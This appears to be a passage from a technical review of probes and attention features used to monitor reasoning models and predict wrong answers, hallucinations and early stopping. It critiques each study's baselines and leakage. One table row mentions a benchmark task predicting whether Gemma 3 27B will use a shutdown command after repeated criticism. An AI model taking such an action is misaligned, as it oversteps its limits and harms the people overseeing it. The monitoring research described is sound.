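The probe tended to be more confident in traces with less hesitation in the text. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, its confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. Those traces had 0.020 reconsiderations, sudden realizations or backtracks per reasoning step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Low confidence in the choice may therefore help predict errors, but this needs to be tested separately against the correct answers.

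### Why pooling over tokens matters

In *Reasoning Theater*, probes with attention pooling reached 87.98% accuracy, while probes on single tokens reached 31.85%. Both did best at layer 32 of about 60, so depth does not explain the gap. Boppana and colleagues describe the useful layers as the second half of the network, although some lower layers also worked.

Suppose that a trace has 500 tokens and the choice is readable at only five of them, where a linear probe would give a score of 2. It would give 0 everywhere else. A probe that reads one random token has a 1% chance of finding the signal. Averaging all 500 scores gives 0.02, which noise could easily hide. An attention probe also learns a relevance score for each token. If this is 6 at the five useful tokens and 0 at the others, the softmax gives those five a combined weight of

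$$\frac{5e^{6}}{5e^{6} + 495} \approx 0.80$$

and the pooled score is 1.6. The probe has kept most of the signal without knowing in advance where it would appear.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from pooling for predicting whether a reasoning model's response would be harmful. Over 28 combinations of model and training data, probes on the last token had an average AUROC of 0.72. Averaging over tokens raised it to 0.91, and taking the maximum of each entry raised it to 0.93. Harmfulness is a different label from answer quality, so this result supports pooling but does not show how predictable wrong answers are.

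A single token can still be enough for a probe if it plays the same role in every text. Cox and colleagues always probed the colon before the reasoning, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues the end of the question. The linear probe on DeepSeek-R1, however, had to work at any position in a long trace, including in the middle of a calculation or a quotation from the question.

### Checking intermediate answers

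Reasoning models often reach an answer, doubt it and try again, so a probe can judge each attempt as it appears. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and on QwQ-32B. They cut each reasoning trace into chunks at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", and merged any chunk without an answer into a neighbouring one. Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the answer in each chunk and compared it with the reference answer.

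The probe read the last layer at the last token of each chunk. It was a small two-layer network, but the search over settings often reduced it to a linear probe. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its AUROC was 0.84 on MATH, 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.67 on a set of logic questions.

These probes classify an answer as correct or incorrect after the model has written it. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues took readings from earlier paragraphs in the chunk. On MATH, probe accuracy was 79% at the end of the chunk, 74% at the 95% mark, 69% halfway through and 65% at the 10% mark.

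They conclude that the hidden states contain information about correctness well before the answer appears. The accuracies alone do not establish this. About 77% of the intermediate answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" would be more accurate than the probe at all of these points except the end of the chunk. AUROC is the fairer measure, because the training procedure gave extra weight to the rarer class, which can lower accuracy even when the probe ranks answers well. AUROC also rose towards the end of the chunk.

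Differences in problem difficulty can also raise these AUROCs. The MATH test set had 3,380 chunks from 491 problems, or about seven per problem. Comparing correct and incorrect intermediate answers from the same trace would remove the effect of problem difficulty, and this is practical because reasoning traces often contain both.

### Stopping the model early

Zhang and colleagues used the probe to end the reasoning as soon as its score for an intermediate answer passed a threshold. The results for the Llama model on MATH were:

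| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| No early stop | 88.6% | 0% |
| Score above 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Score above 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

The loss of 0.4 percentage points at the lower threshold amounts to about two problems. A rule that stopped after the same number of intermediate answers on every problem reached about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe with a threshold of 0.80, which used a similar number of tokens.

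The fixed rule is an easy baseline to beat because it doesn't use anything the model writes. A stronger baseline would use the model's output, for example by stopping when two successive answers agree. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* describes HALT-CoT, a method that stops when the entropy of the model's next answer is low. On GSM8K, it saved 15% to 30% of the tokens while staying within about 0.4 points of the accuracy of full reasoning. The models and problems differ, but output confidence may give a similar saving without a probe.

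Stopping early saves more tokens when the model has settled on its answer long before it stops writing. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 when their probe's confidence reached 95%, and took the probe's prediction as the final answer. On MMLU, this saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, an 80% threshold saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

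At 97% of its original accuracy, a model that was right on 90% of questions would be right on about 87%. The method also needs a fixed list of options, because the probe can only choose between A, B, C and D. Zhang and colleagues' probe works with open-ended answers, but only after the model has written one.

The two rules also differ when the model is wrong. A probe that predicts the model's choice can stop the model when it is confidently wrong, which saves tokens but leaves the error in place, whereas a probe that predicts correctness should let the model continue. Neither rule saves many tokens on a problem the model keeps failing to solve, unless the operator adds another threshold for giving up.

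### Following the score along the trace

A probe that runs at every token produces a sequence of scores, and how the scores change may contain information that any one score lacks. Chrabąszcz and colleagues call this sequence a probe trajectory and tested it on seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their probe combines predictions from several layers, so its results cannot show which depth matters.

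At each token $t$, the probe uses the largest value that each entry of a transformed hidden state has reached so far:

$$\bar{z}_t = \max_{1 \le i \le t} z_i$$

This gives a steadier score than reading one token at a time, where the prediction changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. A running average is also steady, but each new token affects it less as the text grows. After 1,000 tokens, a new token contributes only 0.1% of the average.

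A second classifier receives features of the score's trajectory, such as its trend, its variance and how often it crosses its mean. The most useful features for mathematics measured how unsteady the score was, while the score's final level mattered more for harmful responses.

Mathematical errors were fairly hard to predict without these features, and the ordinary pooled probe had AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the second classifier on six of the seven MATH topics and tested it on the remaining one. Trajectory features did better than the pooled probe in 38 of 49 combinations of model and topic, with an average gain of 0.063.

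This comparison gives the trajectories an advantage, because the second classifier was trained on the model's own results on other MATH problems, while the pooled probe was trained on ProcessBench, a separate set of maths solutions with marked errors. Some of the gain may therefore come from more relevant training data. Retraining the pooled probe on the same MATH answers would separate the effect of the training data from that of the trajectories.

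The classifier came close to its best performance on mathematics with only about the first 5% of the reasoning. Chrabąszcz and colleagues take this as a sign that the instability appears almost immediately. But the classifier also receives the scores from the question, so much of its early success could come from detecting hard problems. Testing it with the question's scores alone, and then on several attempts at the same problem, would show how much the first 5% adds.

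Length could also affect the later scores, because the maximum of a noisy quantity tends to grow with the number of readings. For independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected maximum is about 2.5 after 100 draws and 3.2 after 1,000. Long and short traces can therefore have different pooled values even if the reasoning is equally good, so a trajectory monitor needs a baseline that includes the number of tokens read.

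## Comparing attention features with probes on the same answers

Attention features and probes are usually studied separately, with different models, questions and labels. If one paper reports an AUROC of 0.89 for attention and another reports 0.82 for a probe, the gap may come from easier questions in the first paper. A direct comparison applies both methods to the same answers and measures what each adds to the other.

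### Four nested models

The researcher trains four classifiers on the same labels. One uses only the surface baseline, which includes question difficulty. The other three add attention features, hidden states, or both.

Suppose the AUROC on held-out questions is 0.70 for the baseline, 0.76 with attention features added, 0.80 with hidden states added, and 0.81 with both. Attention features improve the baseline by 0.06 but add only 0.01 to hidden states. Most of their improvement therefore comes from information that the hidden states also contain. Hidden states improve the baseline by 0.10 and still add 0.05 to attention features. Comparing attention features alone with hidden states alone would not show this overlap.

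A fair version has five steps.

1. Collect several answers to each question, label them, and split them by question. Use the same split for all four models.
2. Read attention and hidden states from the same tokens, and pool them over the text in comparable ways.
3. Compress the attention features and the hidden states separately, and leave the few surface features uncompressed.
4. Give each model the same number of tuning attempts on the validation questions, including the choice of layers and heads.
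5. Score all four models once on the test questions, and bootstrap the differences between them.

Reading attention features and probes at the same token takes some care, because the attention weights a model computes while choosing a token don't depend on which token it chooses. Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) point this out in *AggTruth*, and therefore describe each token by the weights from the next step, when the model takes that token as input.

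Kirin compresses its inputs with principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated numbers with a few combinations of them. The same method can compress attention features as a separate block. Without separate compression, 4,096 hidden-state entries could outweigh 1,024 attention features because there are more of them.

Tuning two probes equally means putting the same effort into each, even if their final settings differ. Boppana and colleagues trained their attention probe and their linear probe with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. Those settings may suit one probe better than the other, so trying 30 settings for each would be fairer. The large gap they found between the two probes also suggests that the choice of pooling matters, since an attention feature can easily beat a hidden-state probe that reads the wrong token.

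Bootstrapping the differences makes them more precise because the models' scores rise and fall together. If two AUROCs have standard errors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

If the two models' scores each have a standard error of 0.03 and their correlation is 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.013. Ignoring the correlation would give 0.042. A gain of 0.03 is therefore distinguishable from zero in a paired comparison, even though the two models' separate confidence intervals would mostly overlap.

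### When more features lower the score

None of the studies below fits all four models. The closest is *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small transformer classifier to flag false claims in biographies written by Mistral 7B. GPT-4o split each biography into claims and labelled them. The researchers then varied the classifier's inputs while keeping its general design, and searched extensively for good settings for each set of inputs.

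They evaluated each version by the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well its scores pick out the false claims. A perfect result is 100, and random scoring gives roughly the percentage of claims that are false.

| Inputs | Score |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 58.2 |
| Attention, token probabilities and hidden states | 58.9 |
| Lookback ratios | 60.9 |
| Attention and token probabilities | 64.2 |

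Adding hidden states to attention and token probabilities lowered the score by 5.3 points. Extra inputs can't remove information, so the classifier must have used them badly. The training curves support this. Versions with hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the data, while versions with attention might not overfit even after ten.

The number of inputs probably contributed to the difference. The attention features were each head's weights on a few preceding tokens, and they worked best with two to five tokens. Mistral has 1,024 heads, so that is 2,048 to 5,120 numbers per token. Joining the hidden states of all 32 layers, as in the paper's general formula, would give 131,072. A penalized linear probe on one well-chosen layer would have been a stronger baseline.

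The table also lacks two versions that a nested test needs, one with only token probabilities and one that adds only hidden states to them. The scores have no error bars and come from the validation set that the researchers used for tuning. The result is good evidence that attention features are easier to learn from with this classifier and amount of data, but it doesn't show that they hold more information.

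### Attention to image patches

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026), hidden states predicted whether the final answer was correct far better than attention features did. The study used a pipeline called the VLM Reliability Probe to compare predictors in three models that answer questions about pictures: LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. The attention features measure attention to image patches, the small squares into which these models divide a picture, so the study provides no direct evidence about attention between the steps of written reasoning.

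For each layer, the researchers averaged the attention weights over all heads and answer tokens to make one map of the image. They then computed the map's entropy and counted the separate regions that received strong attention. If sharp attention accompanied correct answers, both numbers should have been lower for those answers.

Over 3,090 questions, correctness had almost no correlation with attention entropy (−0.012, interval −0.047 to 0.024) or the number of extra regions (0.001, interval −0.034 to 0.036). Hiding the most-attended image patches made the model less accurate, so its answers still depend on its attention to the image.

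Mann and colleagues suggest that opposite effects may cancel out. Attention was tightly focused on the right object in about 15% of the LLaVA failures they inspected. It was scattered in about 22% of correct cases, mostly for questions about the whole scene, where broad attention is appropriate. But cancellation between question types can't be the full explanation, because the same attention measures had AUROCs between 0.501 and 0.505 on POPE, a benchmark that only asks whether a given object is in the picture.

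A classifier trained on 11 summary features of attention, such as entropy and peakiness, was right 52% to 55% of the time. Mann and colleagues call this near chance for balanced labels. If they did not balance the labels, always guessing "correct" would have been more accurate than the classifier, because LLaVA answered 67.6% of questions correctly.

They then trained a larger network on the attention maps themselves. With 576 image patches and 32 layers, LLaVA's maps give 18,432 numbers per answer. This network did find a signal, as the results on POPE show:

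| Predictor for LLaVA | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attention entropy | 0.504 |
| Output confidence | 0.541 |
| Linear probe, final layer | 0.620 |
| Network on attention maps from 32 layers | 0.725 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.784 |
| Hidden-state probe, best layer | 0.956 |

The best hidden layer's AUROC was 0.336 higher than the final layer's and 0.231 higher than attention's. Testing only the final layer would therefore have made attention look better, by 0.105. With about 200 test questions, the best hidden layer's lead is far too large to be chance, but attention's lead over the final layer is less certain.

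The gap of 0.336 may not be an effect of depth. Mann and colleagues name layer 31 as LLaVA's probe layer and appear to number its 32 layers from 0, which would make layer 31 the final layer. The best-layer and final-layer probes may then have read the same layer and differed in some other way, such as the penalty or a rescaling step. If the numbering starts at 1, the AUROC fell by 0.336 between neighbouring layers, which would be surprising. Other probes of the same model were right 82.3% of the time at layer 17 and 86.3% at layer 29, so the signal was readable well before the final layer. The paper gives no probe score for the first third of the network.

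The comparison also puts attention at a disadvantage because the attention features were averaged over heads, while the probe received the whole hidden-state vector. Averaging hides any signal that only a few heads carry, and Vazhentsev and colleagues had found such a signal in text.

The comparison also lacks a surface baseline that uses the model's yes-or-no answer. Suppose that half of 1,000 questions have the answer "yes", and that a model says "yes" to all of those and to 150 of the others. All its "no" answers are then correct, and trusting every "no" more than every "yes" gives an AUROC of 0.71. The attention network may have learned little more than which answer the model gave. The answer alone can't explain the hidden-state probe's AUROC of 0.956, but it could explain part of the probe's success.

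Hidden states did less well for PaliGemma, whose best layer reached 0.738, below the 0.808 from agreement among ten answers. The study has no attention network for PaliGemma like the 32-layer one, so attention might have done as well as hidden states. On other benchmarks, output confidence sometimes beat the hidden-state probe. On VQAv2, a set of general questions about images, PaliGemma's confidence had an AUROC of 0.892 and the probe 0.795.

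### The final-layer baseline in text

In text, attention and hidden states can come out almost exactly equal. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, measured the spread of each head's attention by

$$1 - \sum_j a_{ij}^2$$

This measure is 0 when one token gets all the weight and about 0.49 for weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Perfectly even attention gives 0.99 over 100 tokens and 0.999 over 1,000, so the maximum rises much less with length than that of ordinary entropy.

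The same quantity measures how much a small change in the query-key scores would change the attention weights. Ostmeier and colleagues argue that training stabilizes the attention patterns behind well-learned facts, so unstable patterns should accompany wrong answers. In a small model, the measure fell more on trivia questions that the model was learning. The difference was statistically clear but averaged only 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

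The study averaged the attention measure over tokens to get one number per head, then trained the same type of logistic regression on these numbers and on the final layer's hidden states. Across five models and three question-answering datasets, the mean AUROC was 0.867 for attention and 0.868 for hidden states. A logistic regression on lookback ratios reached 0.818. The study pairs scores within each combination of model and dataset, so its intervals show how much the differences vary between combinations. Resampling questions would instead show how precisely each difference is known.

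Ostmeier and colleagues report hidden-state results only for the final layer, which may put the hidden states at a disadvantage. In Mrykhin and Malykh's tests, the median best layer for judging a finished answer was 7 to 11 layers before the end. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) built the detector in *DRIFT* on the idea that middle layers carry confidence signals that the final layer loses. But the disadvantage may be small. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) probed five depths, from the first layer to the last, and found information about false answers throughout the network. Without Ostmeier and colleagues' results for other layers, it is unclear whether a better layer would break the tie.

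Answer length may explain Ostmeier and colleagues' apparently strong result on mathematics. The average spread over all heads, used without any training, predicted final correctness on MATH with an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.700 for token entropy. The models could write at most 768 tokens, and the researchers removed unfinished answers from the training data but not from the test data, where they would count as wrong. Four of the five models reason at length before answering, so unfinished answers are likely on hard problems.

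The differences between models fit this explanation. The untrained score averaged 0.800 to 0.821 across the five test datasets for the three Qwen3 models, which write out their reasoning before answering, but only 0.536 for Llama-3.1-8B, which does not. None of the study's nine baselines uses answer length. Rerunning the test on finished answers alone would show how much of the signal remains.

On formal proofs, Noël's HFER measure scored slightly higher than a linear probe. HFER uses hidden states as well as attention, so this result does not show how attention features alone compare with probes.

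### Support in a source text

The evidence for attention features is stronger when the label is whether a source text supports the answer, as Bazarova and colleagues' results with copying heads suggested. For every head, AggTruth adds up the attention weights that a generated token puts on the source passage, then averages these sums over windows of eight tokens. Unlike the lookback ratio, the sums exclude attention to the instructions and the question. Other versions of AggTruth measure the entropy of attention to the passage or how much the heads in a layer differ.

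Matys and colleagues compared these features with hidden states from the last, fourth-from-last and eighth-from-last layers. They trained on one dataset and tested on another of the same kind, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported tokens.

| Model and task | Attention to the passage | Last-layer hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, questions | 0.723 | 0.739 |
| Llama-2-7B, summaries | 0.706 | 0.678 |
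| Gemma-2-9B, questions | 0.742 | 0.824 |
| Gemma-2-9B, summaries | 0.617 | 0.582 |

In both models, hidden states did better on questions and attention did better on summaries. But attention's lead on summaries shrinks when the hidden states come from a better layer. For Llama-2, the eighth layer from the end reached 0.700, only 0.006 below attention. Llama-2's result on questions also depends on the choice of attention feature, since retrained lookback ratios reached 0.752, higher than the scores in both columns.

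When training and validation answers came from the same dataset, hidden states scored much higher than attention features. For Llama-2 on questions, the eighth layer from the end scored 0.945, while attention to the passage scored 0.799. Leakage may explain part of this gap. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so if the validation folds separated windows instead of whole answers, a probe could score well by matching text from its training data. This would help hidden states more than summed attention weights, because hidden states encode the text in more detail.

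Attention features also did better than hidden states in two other comparisons. *Lookback Lens* (2024) found that lookback ratios did slightly better than a hidden-state classifier, which tended to overfit. Wang and colleagues found attention better for Llama-2-7B only on news summaries, but better on both datasets for Vicuna-7B. For Vicuna-7B, the lookback ratio was right 87% of the time on summaries and 82% on HaluEval, compared with 78% and 76% for the hidden state. That comparison used only the last layer.

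*Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* by Ogasa and Arase (2025) also reports good results for attention, but it has no hidden-state baseline. For every head, the method measures how much attention each output token receives, how evenly that attention is distributed across the tokens attending to it, and how widely the token spreads its own attention. A small transformer then uses these features to mark unsupported tokens. The researchers mainly compare the method with a whole language model that they fine-tuned to find unsupported passages.

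The attention method and the fine-tuned model were both scored by F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are unsupported with the share of unsupported tokens that the method finds. With Llama-3-8B, the attention method scored 55.3 on descriptions of businesses written from structured data, compared with 50.4 for the fine-tuned model. On summaries, the best version of the attention method scored 44.5 against 41.6. On questions, the attention method scored lower than the fine-tuned model, at 56.3 against 59.7.

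The winning version on summaries multiplies each attention weight by the size of the vector that the head retrieves, so it isn't purely an attention feature. Attention weights alone scored 42.7.

Tuning was also unequal. Ogasa and Arase ran up to 200 trials on the business descriptions to tune their classifier, but they list only one set of settings for the fine-tuned model. Attention's lead on the business descriptions shrank from 4.9 points to 0.5 when Qwen2.5-7B replaced Llama.

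Other models, including GPT-4, wrote all of these texts, and Llama and Qwen only processed them. The attention features therefore describe how a second model processes a finished answer. This is useful for checking closed models, but it can't reveal anything that exists only inside the model that wrote the answer.

There is less evidence on using hidden states to detect whether a source supports an answer, but it covers more layers. Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, reports that a linear probe scored above 0.95 F1 on news data at every layer from 12 to 30 and beat a method based on attention patterns. The probe's performance rose sharply in the early layers before levelling off. It had more trouble with logical contradictions, where its F1 was above 0.70.

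If that plateau also exists in Llama-2, the upper layers in AggTruth were a reasonable choice, and using a middle layer would not have changed its results much. The choice of layer is a bigger concern in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Attention does seem better suited to assessing source support than reasoning, because attention weights record retrieval. But the image results are a reason for caution. Whether a picture contains a chair is also a question about a source, and the sharpness of attention to the picture predicted nothing. Sharpness is a separate measurement from the amount of attention on the source, and the successful text methods mostly rely on the amount.

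### Storage and running cost

For a text of 1,000 tokens, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads has

$$32 \times 32 \times 1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \approx 1.02 \text{ billion}$$

entries in its attention tables. About half are zeros, because no token attends to later ones. At two bytes each, the full tables take about 2 gigabytes. One hidden state with 4,096 entries takes 8 kilobytes.

That contrast is a little unfair, since a probe that pools over the text needs a hidden state for every token. One layer of hidden states then takes about 8 megabytes, still 250 times less than the attention tables. The gap widens with length because the tables grow with the square of the number of tokens. At 10,000 tokens, the tables would take about 200 gigabytes and one layer of hidden states about 80 megabytes.

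Attention summaries can be smaller than hidden states, even though the full attention tables are larger. Ostmeier and colleagues keep one number per head, which gives 1,024 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B, a quarter as many as in a single hidden state. Storage is therefore a problem only for researchers who want to save the full tables and choose a summary later.

Computing the summary is harder than storing it, because modern software avoids writing out the attention weights. Moving a large table between a graphics chip's main memory and its small, fast memory takes longer than the arithmetic. Fast attention programs, such as FlashAttention, therefore process the keys and values in blocks. For each query, they keep only the largest score so far, $m$, and two running totals:

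$$\ell = \sum_j e^{s_j - m}, \qquad u = \sum_j e^{s_j - m}\, v_j$$

Here $s_j$ is the scaled score for token $j$ and $v_j$ is its value vector. When a new block contains a higher score $m'$, the program multiplies both totals by $e^{m - m'}$ and continues. At the end, $u / \ell$ is the head's weighted average of the value vectors. The weight of token $j$ is $e^{s_j - m}/\ell$, but $\ell$ is unknown until the last block, and by then the program has discarded the earlier scores.

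Matys and colleagues list this as a limit of AggTruth, which needs the weights on the passage. Kirin could use the standard fast method because hidden states come out of it unchanged. A researcher who wants attention weights can switch to a slower method that stores them, or write a modified program with an extra total. To get the attention on a passage, for example, the program would add up $e^{s_j - m}$ for the passage tokens alone and divide by $\ell$. For Ostmeier and colleagues' measure it would add up the squares, since

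$$1 - \sum_j a_{ij}^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j e^{2(s_j - m)}}{\ell^2}$$

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, $\ell$ is 1.50 and the sum of squares is 1.15, so we again get about 0.49 without storing any weights.

According to published figures, both approaches add little overhead to running the model. Ostmeier and colleagues put theirs below 1%, assuming the attention weights are already available. Shelmanov and colleagues' classifier, with about 10 million parameters, added 5% to the running time. Bhatnagar and colleagues report less than 0.1% for a hidden-state probe. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, the lookback ratio took 36 times as long per token as reading the last hidden state, but attention entropy took only about twice as long. Both features use the same attention weights, so much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers implemented them.

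A monitor that needs only a few heads can avoid the problem. During generation, the model already keeps the keys of earlier tokens in memory. After 1,000 tokens of text, recomputing one head's attention weights for a new token takes 1,000 dot products of length 128, or about 256,000 arithmetic operations. Ten heads would take about 2.6 million, which is negligible compared with the roughly 14 billion that a 7-billion-parameter model needs to produce the token.

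## Checking the signal on new tasks and new models

A detector is most useful where nobody has labelled answers yet, such as on a new kind of question or a newly released model. Most of the scores so far come from detectors tested on the same dataset and model they were trained on. Some earlier results suggest that these scores may not carry over. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' question-only probe did well on trivia but was near chance on GSM8K for some models, and one of Tulchinskii and colleagues' query-key heads was wrong more often than right on a third logic dataset.

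### Holding out a dataset or a model

To test transfer to a new task, the researcher trains the detector on some datasets and tests it on another. To test transfer to a new model, the researcher holds out a whole model instead. In both cases, the researcher must also choose the layer, penalty and threshold using only the training data. Picking the layer that works best on the held-out data would repeat the mistake of picking the best of many heads.

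A detector may score lower on a new dataset because the dataset is harder for any detector, or because what it learned doesn't apply there. Training a second detector on the new dataset helps distinguish these causes. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a program was correct. Its AUROC was 0.844 on the benchmark it was trained on and 0.656 on another. A probe trained on the second benchmark reached 0.688 there, so training on a different benchmark accounts for only 0.032 of the 0.188 drop.

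A detector can also rank answers equally well on a new dataset even though its old threshold no longer works. Suppose a detector flags every answer that scores above 0.5, and on a new dataset all the scores are 0.4 higher. The AUROC stays the same, but the detector now flags almost every answer. A transfer test should therefore report AUROC together with the error rates at a threshold fixed in advance.

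### Judging code in a new language

Campos and colleagues had two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write ten programs for each problem. Each model then answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each of its own programs was correct. Each program has a program label, for whether it passes its tests, and a verdict label, for whether the model judged it correctly. If a model rightly rejects a faulty program, the program label is negative and the verdict label is positive. Both models were mediocre judges, with balanced accuracies between 57% and 74%.

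The study compared six predictors from four families:

- **Output confidence** is the probability of "Yes" for the program label, or of the model's own answer for the verdict label.
- **Agreement between samples** measures how similar the hidden states are across several programs for the same problem.
- **Hidden-state features** include an ordinary linear probe and a method called LAT, which finds the main direction that separates passing programs from failing ones.
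- **Causal features** come from a six-dimensional part of the hidden state. Campos and colleagues trained it so that copying its contents from one example to another also transfers the verdict. A "value probe" reads these six numbers directly, and a second method does the copying and records how the verdicts change.

The language test used the same problems in Python, C++ and Java, with training on one language and testing on another. No problem appeared in both training and testing. The table gives average AUROCs.

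| Model and predictor | Verdict, same language | Verdict, new language | Program, same language | Program, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-Coder, linear probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-Coder, value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.861 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss, confidence | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss, linear probe | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
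| gpt-oss, value probe | 0.713 | 0.646 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

All the trained predictors in the table lost some accuracy, but confidence lost almost none because its only adjustable setting is a temperature. The value probe held up best on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, beating the best predictor outside the causal family by 0.042 on average (interval 0.021 to 0.063). The probe's small size does not explain this advantage, since probes on random six-dimensional parts of the hidden state reached only 0.48 to 0.61 in a new language. The value probe had no such advantage on gpt-oss or on the program label.

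For Qwen3-Coder, linear verdict probes transferred poorly between LiveCodeBench, which has algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries. A probe trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.480 on BigCodeBench, and one trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.516 on LiveCodeBench, both close to chance.

Campos and colleagues conclude that program correctness transfers better between benchmarks, and the AUROCs stay well above chance. However, training brought almost no benefit on the new benchmark. For both models and in both directions, the best trained predictor beat plain confidence, the probability of "Yes", by at most 0.006. An operator with no labels from the new benchmark would have done about as well using that probability.

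Much of the signal that transfers reflects question difficulty. In a new language, the AUROC for program correctness ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 over all programs, but only from 0.58 to 0.64 between programs for the same problem. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe on the last token of the problem, before the model had written any code, reached 0.891 in the training language, compared with 0.886 for a probe with access to the finished program. Between programs for the same problem, the probe on the problem's last token was at chance (0.514), as expected, because it had no access to the code.

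Agreement between samples was no more reliable. It can only rank whole problems, and its AUROC for predicting whether Qwen3-Coder would solve a problem was 0.504 on LiveCodeBench and 0.658 on BigCodeBench.

None of the six predictors uses attention weights. The study also provides little evidence about early layers, because the causal features for Qwen3-Coder came from layers 33 to 43, in the upper part of the network.

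### Right answers with flawed reasoning

A new dataset can also break the usual link between correct answers and sound reasoning. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) damaged good solutions to maths problems but kept their answers. They removed a premise from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or replaced the argument with a circular one.

All nine commercial and open models in the main test solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but many failed to detect the damage. GPT 5 identified only 51.6% of the damaged solutions as flawed, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, identified 83.4%. People identified 74.5%, although their accuracy was close to chance when a step was missing. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about how much a solution is allowed to leave out.

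To find out whether hidden states register the flaws, Sun and colleagues sorted the solutions into three groups according to the verdicts of gpt-oss-20b:

- **Group A:** sound solutions that the model accepted.
- **Group B:** flawed solutions that the model accepted.
- **Group C:** flawed solutions that the model rejected.

A linear probe used the hidden state at the last token of the solution, before the model began its evaluation. After training on groups A and C, the probe was right about 89% of the time on held-out solutions from those groups at layer 18 of 24, but less than half the time on group B. In three Qwen models, the best layers were also in the middle or upper part of the network, and the probes also fell to chance or below on group B.

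The choice of training groups makes this failure likely. In groups A and C, the model's verdict always matches the validity of the reasoning, so a probe that only predicts the verdict would score perfectly on them but be wrong on every solution in group B. Sun and colleagues trained on random labels as a control, but this can't distinguish a validity probe from a verdict probe, because both would do well on the real labels. The result is still a useful warning, because a researcher who tested only on ordinary cases would have reported 89%.

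Adding group B to the training data would force the probe to learn something other than the verdict. When Sun and colleagues did this, accuracy on group B stayed near chance, so they concluded that a linear probe can't separate these solutions from valid ones.

Their results for separate kinds of flaw are more mixed. Gpt-oss-20b rejected 22.8% of the solutions with shuffled steps, while a probe trained on all three groups detected 84.0%. If both figures describe similar sets of solutions, at least 61.2% of the shuffled solutions (84.0% minus 22.8%) were caught by the probe but accepted by the model. Since the model accepted 77.2%, the probe would have caught at least 79% of those it accepted. For missing steps, the same calculation gives at least 27%. For missing premises, the probe did slightly worse than the model.

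Hidden states therefore seem to contain evidence of some flaws that the model's verdict does not reflect. Shuffling may be a special case, because a probe can learn to detect the disturbed text without using information about the argument's validity. Training on three kinds of flaw and testing on the fourth would show whether the probe has learned anything more general about validity.

### Probes, word counts and language-model readers

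Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built a benchmark of nine tasks that are hard to solve by reading a reasoning trace. Most of the traces come from Qwen3-32B. They resampled the model many times to get reliable labels. For example, they labelled a trace as about to end only if at least 45 of 50 continuations stopped soon afterwards. In several tasks, they also matched positive and negative examples by length.

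They compared three kinds of probe with TF-IDF word counts and with GPT-5.2, which read the trace and gave a judgment. The three kinds were linear probes, attention probes, and probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero. None of these probes uses the model's attention weights.

The main score for the seven yes-or-no tasks is the share of positive examples a method gets right multiplied by the share of negative examples it gets right. A coin flip scores 0.25, and answering "yes" every time scores 0. The researchers fixed each threshold before testing on new data.

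| What the method has to predict | What worked best on new data |
|---|---|
| Whether the model will soon stop reasoning | All three kinds of probe, with AUROCs above 0.90 |
| Whether Gemma 3 27B will use a shutdown command after repeated criticism | Linear and sparse-autoencoder probes |
| Whether the user's stated opinion swayed the answer | Word counts, which lost the least |
| Whether a professor's hint swayed the answer | Attention probes, with a score of 0.67 |
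| Whether the answer is unusual for this model | Nothing clearly; most methods barely beat chance |
| Whether the trace is unusually long for this question | GPT-5.2, with attention probes about as good |
| How a trace will change the model's reported confidence | Nothing; all methods were near chance |

Probes or word counts beat GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks, but no method was best on all nine. GPT-5.2 did especially badly at predicting when the model would stop. When given a few examples and asked for a yes-or-no answer, it answered "yes" for every trace, although half were negative. Ivanova and colleagues tested only one model as a reader, so a newer model or a different prompt might do better.

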